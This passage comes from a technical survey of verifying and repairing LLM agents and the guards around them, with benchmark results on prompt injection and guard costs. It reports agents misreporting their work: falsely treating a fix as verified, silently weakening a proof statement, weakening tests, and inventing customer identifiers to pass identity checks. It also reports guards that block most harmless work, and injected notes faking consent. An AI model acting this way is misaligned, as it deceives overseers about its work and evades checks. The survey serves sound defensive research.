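The contract check also found faults that a language model missed. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 to rate the six workflows for software bugs. It gave scores of 2, 0 and 8 to the three that had passed the check, and 4, 5 and 8 to the three that had failed.

### Tracing a failed run to one step

A workflow can pass the contract check and still fail on a particular problem. When this happens, LeanEvolve, the repair part of Lean4Agent, compares the recorded run with the contracts to find the step that went wrong. Lean or another program checks the exactly defined conditions, and a language model judges the rest. Another language model then uses the diagnosis to rewrite the faulty part of the workflow.

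In one example, the agent corrected a symptom of a bug in the web framework Django without finding the cause, then treated its fix as verified. Two tests still failed, so LeanEvolve traced the failure to the verification step. The revised instructions required the agent to examine every failing test and to continue only when all tests passed. On the next run, the agent fixed the bug.

The formal part of the contract did not catch this failure. It required only that the evidence for the fix be non-empty text, and Lean confirmed that it was. The diagnosis came from the test results and from the language model acting as judge. A stronger postcondition, such as "all relevant tests pass", would let an ordinary program detect the failure, but the contract layer would assume that the step can meet it. To rule the failure out, developers would need code that runs the tests itself and blocks the submission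 of any fix that fails them.

### A second attempt at the same problem

After revising a workflow, LeanEvolve runs it again on the problem it failed to solve. On the software bugs, this raised the average share of solved problems by 7.47 percentage points, from about 58% to 66%. A language model made some of the revisions without a formal diagnosis, and excluding those, the gain was 5.07 points.

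These gains are hard to interpret. The total includes every problem solved on either attempt, so a second attempt cannot lower it. A second attempt with the unchanged workflow would probably also have solved some more problems, but the experiment did not test this. The revisions for software bugs could also use the benchmark's own test results, which an agent fixing a new bug would not have.

The questions about papers provide a better comparison because the agents received no detailed feedback on their answers. Wang and colleagues took 20 questions that the agents had answered wrongly and revised the workflows with and without a formal diagnosis. The diagnosis improved accuracy with all five language models, by an average of 7.00 percentage points, although that is fewer than two of the 20 questions.

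In either case, the rerun is a regression test and does not prove that a family of failures can no longer occur. The Django workflow passed the contract check before its failure, and rewriting the instructions of one step does not change the assumptions behind that check. By the formula for clean reruns, a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% on the same problem. It also does not show how the revised workflow performs on other bugs. Developers would have to run it on the bugs that the old workflow solved to find out whether the new instructions made any of them fail.

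## Late 2025 and 2026: repairing the guard around the agent

A better workflow helps only if the language model follows it. A guard works even when the model doesn't follow instructions, and its rules are explicit, so a verifier can analyse them directly. But the rules can be wrong. Repair A, for example, blocked a second refund of 80 euros but allowed a second refund of 50 euros. Since late 2025, researchers have used verifiers and solvers to find and repair such mistakes without changing the language model.

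### Correcting policy code with counterexamples

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a security request in plain English, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A language model turns the request into a policy function, a short Python program that allows or denies an action. It also writes a contract for the function, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. The tool then resolves ambiguities in the request and runs ordinary tests on the code. Finally, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove

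{precondition} policy function {postcondition},

which means that if the inputs satisfy the precondition, the result will satisfy the postcondition. If the proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample or an error trace, and the language model revises its work. This continues until the proof succeeds or the tool reaches its limit on rounds.

A successful proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, far more than any list of tests. However, the language model may respond to a counterexample by changing either the code or the contract. Suppose the function uses the first version of Repair B's rule, which accepted negative refunds, and the verifier returns a request for −50 euros as a counterexample. If the language model changes the code to check that the amount is positive, the guard will deny the request. If it instead adds "the amount is positive" to the precondition, the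 proof also succeeds, but the guard still allows −50 and the proof no longer covers that case. Miculicich and colleagues therefore rely on the user to check the contract.

The function also needs structured inputs, which another language model call extracts from the agent's text at run time. If that call extracts 80 euros instead of 800, the verified function correctly applies its rules to the wrong amount. On a web-browsing benchmark, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it denied were legitimate.

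On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, no attack succeeded against VeriGuard or against a simpler guard that asked a language model whether an action broke the policy. But agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard, for example 63.3% instead of 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks stopped succeeding before they added formal verification. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence about what formal verification contributes, which would show up mainly on inputs outside the benchmark.

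How the guard responded to a violation mattered a great deal. The researchers compared five responses with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain the violation and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

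### Repairing access rules against a list

By contrast, *CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) guarantees a repair only for the access requests on a list. It repairs the policies that control access to data and services on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Each policy consists of statements that allow or deny certain actions on certain resources. AWS grants a request if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. The policies apply to both people and programs, so they can restrict an agent.

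An administrator lists requests that the policy must allow and others that it must deny. A solver checks each one and looks for the cause of any wrong decision. The cause may be a statement that allows too much, one that denies too much, or the lack of one that allows a legitimate request. A language model receives the solver's findings and rewrites the policy, and the solver checks the list again. After five rounds without a full repair, CloudFix keeps the best policy it has found.

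Hall and colleagues tested this on 282 faulty policies that users had posted on an AWS forum, using lists of requests that a program generated. The table shows how often the repaired policy handled every request on the list correctly.

| Requests on the list | With the solver's report | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.0% | 48.2% |
| 20 | 60.3% | 52.8% |
| 30 | 54.3% | 22.3% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 0% |

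The report helped, but the language model, CodeLlama with seven billion parameters, could not handle long lists. All seven policies it repaired for 50 requests had only one statement each.

The solver checks only the requests on the list. In some failed repairs, the language model dropped a condition that allowed access only from certain network addresses. A policy without that condition could still pass the check if every listed request came from a permitted address.

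Hall and colleagues also tried repaired policies on 15 unseen variants of a request that differed only in the resource. The policies decided 84.9% of them correctly. This is encouraging, but it only shows how the policies handled the close variants tested. To prove something about a whole family of requests, the administrator would have to state a general rule, such as "nobody outside the company can delete a file". A solver could then treat the request as an unknown and search for any that breaks the rule.

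### How LeanGuard decides

LeanGuard, the guard in which Sankar and colleagues use dispatch reservations, checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean. A language model drafts the policy from a written document, and people review and correct it. It can contain three kinds of rules:

- A permit places a call in an authorised class. Without a permit, LeanGuard denies the call.
- A requirement adds a condition, for example that the customer has confirmed the exchange.
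- A prohibition rules a call out even if everything else is in order. One of them bans exporting passwords and other credentials.

If p, r and f stand for the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to a call, LeanGuard's decision is

allow ⇔ (p₁ or p₂ or …) and (r₁ and r₂ and …) and not (f₁ or f₂ or …) and no errors.

A broad permit therefore cannot override an unmet requirement or a prohibition.

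Many rules depend on what has already happened, and LeanGuard has three operators for them. PREVIOUS requires that a condition held at the last relevant event. ONCE requires that a matching event occurred earlier. SINCE requires that a condition has held continuously since some event, for example that a customer has stayed logged in since proving their identity. Developers can limit each operator to a period of time or to events about one customer or order, so looking up one order does not count as looking up another.

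The last part of the formula, "no errors", covers missing evidence. Suppose a shop allows a refund if the order is not marked as disputed. If the dispute record is missing, a poorly written program might evaluate "marked as disputed" as false and allow the refund. LeanGuard treats missing or malformed data as an error and denies the call.

The agent also cannot supply its own evidence. LeanGuard reads facts from the shop's database and never treats text in a tool's output as evidence, so a planted note saying the customer has approved an exchange has no effect. A real confirmation is valid for only one exact action and can be used only once.

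### What the soundness theorem guarantees

The policy language has a program that evaluates the rules and a separate mathematical definition of what they mean. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the two agree for every policy and every history, so any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy as mathematically defined. LeanGuard does not need a new proof for each call because Lean checks the proof when developers build the policy.

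The theorem guarantees that LeanGuard applies the rules correctly, even if the policy is bad. Showing that the rules prevent overpayment would take a further proof, like the one for Repair B's invariant. Developers can write such proofs in Lean about the same code that runs in the guard. The researchers did this for one family of policies, proving that every allowed call has a valid authorisation for each of its effects and, where necessary, an unused confirmation.

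As in the refund example, the theorem protects a real system only if the observations are accurate and the agent cannot bypass the guard. People also have to write the correct policy, and something has to turn a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a language model took the place of the confirmation screen, and some of the consent it recorded was wrong.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, attach much the same conditions to their guard, FORGE. Its rules can track information through a chain of events. For example, one rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends, even indirectly, on both a confidential file and an untrusted document. A guard that checked only the email tool and its arguments could miss the leak, because they may look harmless in isolation.

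### The cost in customer service

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company under written policies. Five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion weights, each attempted 278 tasks without a guard, with a guard that only reported a denial, and with a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

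Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, they carried out none. This follows from the design, since LeanGuard passes on only the calls it has allowed, and replaying every run confirmed it.

| Tasks completed | No guard | Denial only | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Shop | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
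| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom company | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

With hints, the overall fall of 1.8 percentage points could be due to chance. The fall was larger for the shop, at 7.9 points, and a separate test with one of the models found a similar pattern. One possible reason is that the shop's Lean policy allows each order to be modified only once, which is stricter than the written policy. Calls broke this rule 158 times in the two guarded settings, but Sankar and colleagues do not measure how many tasks failed because of it.

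The hints made agents less likely to repeat a blocked call, and the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. But agents still rarely met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. They did so for 5.5% of denied actions without hints and 9.1% with them.

### A read-only agent under attack

The second benchmark, DTap, tests whether attackers can misuse an agent. Direct attacks put the malicious instruction in the request, while indirect ones hide it in something the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read the customer's records and public data but not to change anything. With this read-only access, LeanGuard stopped most attacks but also blocked most of the useful work.

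| | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Harmless tasks completed, telecom only | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded, telecom only | 55.1% | 2.4% |

The telecom tasks rarely involve changing anything, so the guard did not reduce the number of harmless tasks completed there. In travel, finance and law, the agents completed no harmless tasks. Across all areas, agents failed 1,918 harmless tasks with the guard that they had completed without it. In 992 of these, LeanGuard refused to register a patient in the medical system, and in another 810 it blocked a change that nobody had authorised it to allow.

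These results come from the permissions as much as from the guard. A travel agent is hard to trick into a fraudulent booking if it cannot book anything. A useful deployment would have to allow some changes, and attackers could try to exploit those permissions, so it would probably get less protection than was measured here.

Some attacks need no tool call. An agent can do harm through its reply alone by misstating a customer's bill, asking for passport details under a false pretext or giving a manipulated diagnosis. In customer service and travel, such attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without a guard and 30.2% with LeanGuard. In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the guard worked as designed and allowed no call that changed anything, but the harm was in text that it does not check.

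### Repairing a single call

When LeanGuard denies a call, Lean can search for a similar call that the policy allows. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent tries to spend 70. If the task permits a smaller amount, changing 70 to 40 makes the call acceptable. For a call with arguments x in a situation c, the search looks for new arguments x′ such that

x′ keeps the user's intention, and the policy allows x′ in situation c.

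Developers define which edits preserve the intention. The search tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference and returns the first call that it can prove the policy allows.

Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,613 denials from τ²-bench. In 252, the fault was in the call's arguments, so editing them might have helped. The search found a proved repair for 88 of these, in a median time of two milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. The method could not repair the other 1,361 denials because the agent needed a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval, or should not have made the call.

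The search ran only after the conversations had ended, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own. It completed the task in 16 of those 22 cases, compared with only seven of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs were often right, although agents that found the correct call may have been doing better anyway.

Each proof is valid only for the situation in which Lean found it. If another refund goes out in the meantime, the repaired call may no longer be acceptable, so it has to pass the guard like any other call.

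Repairing a policy is a different problem. It means finding new rules P′ such that

for every situation c and every call x, if P′ allows x in c, then x satisfies the property.

The new rules must also still allow legitimate calls. Call repair assumes that the existing rules are correct, so it can exploit a fault in them. Suppose the refund guard omits pending refunds and checks only that refunded + x ≤ paid. On an 80-euro order, 20 euros have been refunded and 60 are pending. The agent requests another 80, which the guard denies. The search changes the amount to 60 and proves that the policy allows it. If both the pending refund and the new one go through, the shop will have refunded 140 euros.

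A policy repair can also block legitimate requests when the rule learned from a real failure is too broad, as Noor and Jiang (2026) found in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*.

### A guarantee that survives retraining

Developers often keep training the models inside an agent, which can undo a repair to the weights. SafeAdapt deals with this by keeping every weight within a proven interval. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the weights change freely and puts a check around each call to the model.

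Every call has a contract, which a language model proposes when it designs the agent. At run time, the surrounding code takes these steps:

1. It asks the model for an output and checks it against the contract.
2. If the output fails, it tells the model which conditions failed and asks again, up to a fixed number of times.
3. If every attempt fails, it uses the output of a simple fallback program that a verifier has proved to satisfy the contract.

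The final output has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so it satisfies the contract in both cases. If Φ is the condition on the input x, Ψ the condition on the output and g the checked call with weights θ, then

for every θ and every x, Φ(x) implies Ψ(x, g(x, θ)).

The proof never uses the values of the weights. Neither does the proof with a havoc oracle, so it holds for any language model. SEVerA builds the whole agent from such calls. A language model writes the program in Dafny, the verifier returns any paths on which the program fails, and the language model tries again, as in CEGIS. Once the program passes, its guarantee also holds for every setting of the weights.

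In one task, the agent adds annotations to a Dafny program so that the verifier can prove it correct. Earlier agents had cheated by altering the program, much as Lee's test-repair agent weakened its tests. SEVerA's contract forbids any change except annotations, and the fallback returns the program untouched, which is safe but does not solve the task. Further training rewards the model for meeting the contract without the fallback, so that the agent needs it less often.

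Banerjee and colleagues report no violations in any of their four kinds of task. On the annotation task, the agent succeeded on 97.0% of programs, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. On the airline part of τ²-bench, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 52.6% of tasks, more than an earlier constrained agent using the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The guarantee depends on what users state about the tools and library functions, and SEVerA does not check those statements.

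### Checking a plan before acting

A guard that checks tool calls one at a time can let an agent reach a point where it has no acceptable way to finish. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is meant to prevent this by verifying a complete plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a graph that branches on what the tools return. The Dafny verifier checks that every call meets the tool's conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

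Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight booking. The airline allows this within 24 hours, provided that no flight in the booking has already departed. A language model writes a plan that looks up the booking, checks its age and cancels it. Dafny rejects the plan because one path cancels without checking for departed flights. The model uses this result to repair the plan, retrying up to eight times. If no plan passes completely, the agent proceeds with the best one, and a run-time monitor blocks any call that would break a rule.

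Verifying the plan also makes it possible to enforce actions the agent must take later. One benchmark requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A guard can block the write, but it cannot make the agent read the file afterwards. Soteria checks that every successful path includes the read, and checks again at the end of the task for anything left undone.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks with four language models. It had no violations, and it completed 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points more tasks without a violation than the best of four alternatives. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 90.4% of the τ²-bench shop tasks, while the best alternative completed 46.5%. On the customer service tasks, though, it cost about 1.7 to 6.7 times as much per task as an agent with no guard, because it made a new plan at every turn.

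The researchers added the parts one by one on the airline tasks to see which mattered. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the percentage completed without breaking a rule.

| Setup | GPT-5.4 mini: completed | Without a violation | Gemini 3 Flash: completed | Without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 54% | 44% | 58% | 32% |
| Verified plan | 56% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
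| Verified plan with reusable parts | 54% | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| The same, with the monitor | 60% | 60% | 62% | 62% |

Verification alone removed few violations. Some plans did not pass every check, and the agents did not always follow the plans that did. The monitor removed the remaining violations without lowering the number of completed tasks, perhaps because a blocked agent could return to its plan. This explanation is untested, because no setup used the monitor without a plan. Two other run-time monitors without plans did much worse in the main comparison, but they also enforced their rules less completely.

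### When a safe agent does not finish

Blocking actions can also mean that an agent completes almost no tasks safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on an earlier version of the airline and shop tasks, in 2,970 runs. In the guarded setup, the same language model planned each action, proposed it and then checked it against the policy. The check intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule.

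After a blocked action, the agents completed at most 21% of the airline tasks and almost none of the shop tasks. They used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without the checks. In many of the tasks they completed, they had made up a customer number to get past the identity check. Sah and colleagues propose accepting only identifiers that appear in recorded data, which a guard like LeanGuard could enforce.

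This setup was weaker than a formal guard because the checker was a language model, and after three rejected attempts the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway. The low rate of safe completion therefore reflects both forbidden actions that the system carried out and tasks that the agents abandoned. Dantas and colleagues consider the result one of the most important in their survey, but note that it comes from a single study and needs replication.

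LeanGuard's agents also rarely recovered after a denial, yet they completed about 71% of their tasks. One likely reason is that they seldom needed to recover. In the separate test with one Qwen model, LeanGuard blocked a call in only 65 of 400 runs. The same guard reduced task completion far more on DTap's read-only tasks, where harmless work often required a forbidden change.

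## What proven repairs leave open in deployment

A proved repair protects a deployed agent only if the property expresses what the developers meant, the model includes everything the real system can do, and the computer calculates as the proof assumes. These assumptions must still hold after the developers update the system. Each has failed before, and several of the clearest examples come from verified compilers and distributed systems, which have a longer history than verified AI agents.

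### Proving the wrong statement

A property written by a language model can have valid syntax but the wrong meaning. GPT-4o, now an old model, produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases on the benchmark behind the translation figures that Dantas and colleagues cite, but about three quarters of those translations described the wrong problem. The rate for current models may be quite different. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main findings their lowest grade for certainty. *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses a model checker to grade translations into TLA+.

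A language model can also change a correct property while it works on the proof. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove that one stage of a compiler preserves what programs do. The proof was about 7,800 lines long and took roughly 96 hours. A person guided the model but wrote almost none of the proof.

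Part of the plan concerned programs that never stop. The theorem gives each program a limited number of steps, called fuel. Whenever the original program runs out of fuel, the translated program must also run out, with at least as much fuel:

fuel of the translated program ≥ fuel of the original program.

This turned out to be false, because the translation can shorten a program. In one case, the original takes three steps and the translation takes two. Claude deleted the inequality and set the translated program's fuel to zero, without reporting the problem. Any program that starts with no fuel runs out immediately, so the new statement would be true even of a completely wrong translation.

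Paraskevopoulou's team discovered the change while proving the top-level theorem, and the finished proof covers only programs that stop. A weakened intermediate step can cause trouble like this when a later theorem needs the missing part. But in a proof about an agent, no later theorem depends on the final property, so someone has to read that property to notice that it has become weaker. This is manageable because theorem statements and definitions are much shorter than proofs, as Wang (2026) notes in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*.

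### Comparing the model with the code

Developers can use trace validation to test whether a model fits their code. They record what the code does, then use a model checker to see whether the model allows the same sequence. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this method to grade AI-written TLA+ models of eleven real systems. They added logging to each system's code, ran it and gave the logs to TLC, the TLA+ model checker. A model's score was the share of logged actions that TLC could replay in the model without a mismatch.

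Language models did well at writing formal models of small pieces of code, such as a lock of about 200 lines, but struggled with large ones, such as implementations of Raft, a protocol that keeps several copies of data in agreement. Few of the formal models they wrote matched the code in detail. Language models have improved since 2025. The task is hard for experts too, who can need months or years to model a real system, but the effort can be worthwhile. Engineers have used formal models of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other distributed programs, to find deep bugs and verify the fixes.

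The refund guard shows what trace validation can catch. Suppose the code around the guard still records every timeout as a failure, and the shop logs one run.

| Logged event | Pending total in the log | Pending total in the model |
|---|---|---|
| The guard sends a refund request for 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The call times out | 0 | 80 |

In the model, a timeout leaves the pending total unchanged, so the replay stops at the second event. The replay exposes the fault even if the agent never retries and the customer receives the right amount. A rerun of the original incident would reveal the fault only if the agent retried.

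Which faults developers can find depends on where events are logged. If the shop logs the event after the faulty code has relabelled it, the log shows a failure followed by a drop in the pending total, which the model allows. The clerk's manual refund never appears in the guard's log, so developers can find it only by also checking the payment provider's ledger.

Matching logs, like clean reruns, cover only some of what the code can do. A model that allows every behavior fits any log, so a good match is useful only with a proof that the same model satisfies the property.

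### Rounding errors and trusted tools

Proofs about neural networks usually treat weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers round them. The tiny network from the discussion of weight repairs shows how this can matter. Its point repair changed the first output weight from 1 to 9/7, which made the output at x = 1.75 exactly 0:

(9/7 × 1.75) − (3 × 0.75) = 2.25 − 2.25 = 0.

In 32-bit arithmetic, a computer stores 9/7 as a slightly smaller number. A chip that rounds after the multiplication gets 2.25, which leads to an output of 0. A chip that multiplies and adds in a single operation rounds only at the end and outputs about −0.00000003. The property requires an output of at least 0, so the repaired network satisfies it at this point on the first chip and violates it on the second. Developers can avoid this by requiring a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

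Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can search for inputs on which rounding makes a verifier's claim false. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision.

Szász and colleagues found the more general problem that the order of operations also affects the result. In 64-bit arithmetic that rounds down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Chips that work on many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order on each run. The researchers proved that a verifier can be right about the real-valued network and wrong about the deployed one. They also built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculation and change their behaviour accordingly. These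 networks misled every verifier they tested. Running the verifier with exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

These networks were deliberately malicious, so the experiments do not show how often rounding breaks an ordinary repair. The experiments matter most to developers who verify a network that someone else trained. As a possible solution, Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, in which a verifier can bound the rounding error. A refund guard can avoid rounding by counting money in whole cents.

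Proofs also depend on the tools that check them. For example, the guarantees in *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a set of proof tasks about real systems, hold only if the TLA+ proof system and the solvers behind it are correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Most were in the unverified code that connected the protocols to the network and the disk, the rest were in the specifications and verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols. This is encouraging about the proofs, but it suggests that developers should test connecting code especially carefully, including the code that turns timeouts into failures in the refund example.

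### Which proofs survive an update

Developers change agents often, and the effect on a proof depends on what its model left open.

| What the proof shows | New language model, weights or prompt | New tool or changed surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Repair B keeps refunds within the sum paid | Still holds | Fails if a new tool can pay customers without going through the guard |
| PocketFlow blocks forbidden actions | Still holds | Needs a new proof for each new type of action |
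| A TraceFix protocol cannot deadlock | Holds for the protocol, but the agents may depart from it, as they did in the remaining deadlocks | Needs a new check if the protocol gains a lock or a message |
| SafeAdapt's agent avoids unsafe actions | Holds while every weight stays within its interval | Needs a new proof |
| WARP's classifier labels the listed texts correctly | Needs a new run on those texts | Still holds, since the classifier uses no tools |
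| ReachECO's controller avoids collisions | Needs a new proof | Needs a new proof |

The first two proofs still hold with a new language model, but changes elsewhere in the system can make an invariant false. Wang describes such a case in CertiGC, a verified garbage collector (software that reclaims memory a program no longer needs). CertiGC's original proof relied on the invariant that no older object points to a younger one, which was true because programs could not change an object after creating it.

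The developers then allowed such changes, so an old object could start pointing to a young one. Because the collector often examines only the young objects, it could have missed a young object that was still in use. The repair records every pointer from an old object to a young one, and the new invariant requires this record to be complete. Assuming the old invariant still held would have made the proof easier, but the proof would not have covered programs that used the new feature.

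OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the new invariant, and Wang judged it to be the right one. After the proof assistant accepted the main theorem, an audit found the old condition still in place between the program's specification and the theorem. The proof assistant could not have detected this mistake, because a theorem with an unnecessary assumption is still valid.

The refund guard has a similar weakness, because no step in its proof changes the sum paid. If the shop refunds 80 euros and the customer's bank later reverses the original 80-euro payment, the sum paid falls to 0 and the shop has lost 80 euros. To cover this case, the developers would have to add reversals to the model and decide how long to wait before refunding a payment that the bank can still reverse.

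Language models can make it cheaper to write a new proof after an update. On *TLAPS-Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol proved or refuted 44.3% of the statements within three attempts, for about $329 in total. This would help a team that changes its agent every week a lot, but the team would still need a plan for the proofs the model could not complete.

### Fifteen incidents in one agent runtime

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines how well tests and checks worked on a personal assistant agent in daily use. The agent runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner's messaging apps. It had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on its rules and configuration. None of these was a proof, but the study shows what kinds of failure developers fail to anticipate.

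Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automated indicator showed it as healthy. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which it treated as an ordinary file. The software running the agent treated any text in that file as an instruction to answer with a short acknowledgement when nothing needed attention. Another component removed those acknowledgements before delivery, so the user received no replies for 13 hours. A guard that restricted the agent to its own workspace would have allowed it to save the notes, because the file was in the workspace. A formal model that assumed saving a note had no other effect would not have included this failure.

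Wu then audited the first 15 incidents.

| Finding | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Existing checks could have prevented it | 0 of 15 |
| Existing checks could have given a partial warning | 2 of 15 |
| The cause was of a kind that no check had considered | 12 of 15 |
| Checks added afterwards block at least half of that class of failure | 13 of 15 |

The study's claim that its checks block 87% of failures from recurring comes from the last row, which records operators' judgement of the new checks, not a count of recurrences. The zero in the first row partly reflects the sample, which included only failures that no indicator had reported and so left out any problem a check had caught early. The 12 incidents with an unforeseen kind of cause are more informative. Proofs can miss such failures too, since a proof rules out only failures that violate a property somebody has thought to write.

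The study also shows that repairing one instance of a mistake does not prevent others of the same kind. The operators fixed a script that used a software library without loading it, and two days later an automated tool put the same mistake into eight other scripts. For some recurring mistakes, the operators wrote a scanner that searches all the code for the pattern. They recorded no recurrence of any mistake covered by a scanner, but they had only weeks to observe this. Some repairs also caused new failures. For example, a helper meant to retry failed commands silently stopped the scripts that called it, in twenty places.

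All of this comes from one system on one computer over eight weeks. Wu and Claude, which had helped to build the system, classified the incidents, and nobody independent repeated the classification. The study omits failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended.

### What a second attempt achieves by itself

An agent that succeeds after a repair might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, measured how often this happens. Small language models had to look up figures with tools and report a total. Simple programs checked whether the total followed from the figures and whether the agent had made all the required calls. They correctly flagged 55 runs as wrong. The system returned each of these runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, then let it continue with different kinds of help.

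| Help given on the second attempt | Wrong runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check the work | 36% |
| The details of the error, with figures | 36% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |

The best repair fixed 45% of the runs, but a plain retry, shown in the first row, accounts for 16 of those percentage points. The instruction to use the calculator appears to repair more than a quarter of the runs, but the difference from a plain retry could be due to chance. After a correction for testing five kinds of repair, only giving the agent the name of the failed check was clearly better than a plain retry. Surprisingly, giving the agent the figures did not help it more, although nearly half of those messages contained the correct total.

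The best repair raised success over all 120 tasks from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs, because the checks had flagged none of them. This test used small models and simple tasks, so the percentages may not apply to other agents, but tests of other agents still need a control. If developers made a useless change to this agent and reran a failed case, it would still succeed about one time in six. LeanEvolve's second attempts at software bugs had no such control. A controller that always gives the same answer in the same state does not need one.

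### Waymo's school bus repair

Waymo's driverless taxis are a public example of an agent that kept failing after a repair. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains the cause. The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. It had caused no known problem of this kind until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. A correct proof about the older software might have stopped applying after this release.

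Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. It installed the update in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and later issued a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall report mentions "successful validation" before the update but does not mention a proof. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to.

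The school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that it had recorded five more violations after a letter of 5 November announced the fix, but some of those cars may not yet have had the update. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists clearer cases on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. In early December, Waymo tested two cars with seven of the district's buses for four hours. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, a district official counted two or three more violations afterward.

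The January case shows how a repaired failure can recur from a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, the car first stopped for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

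A proof about how the car ranks its priorities would not have prevented this. A model checker would easily have found the January sequence if the model had also included the assistant and allowed either answer in any situation. The repair would be harder, because a car that ignored every "No" might wait indefinitely behind a parked bus with its lights off. The proof would also have to assume how reliably the car's cameras recognise the signals.

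On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the November 2025 fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, and that their causes are still under investigation. Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, though schools were closed for part of that period. The fix did not eliminate all cases in which a car passes a stopped school bus. It may have made them rarer, but the published counts do not show how many buses the cars encountered.

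### Can a world model be good enough?

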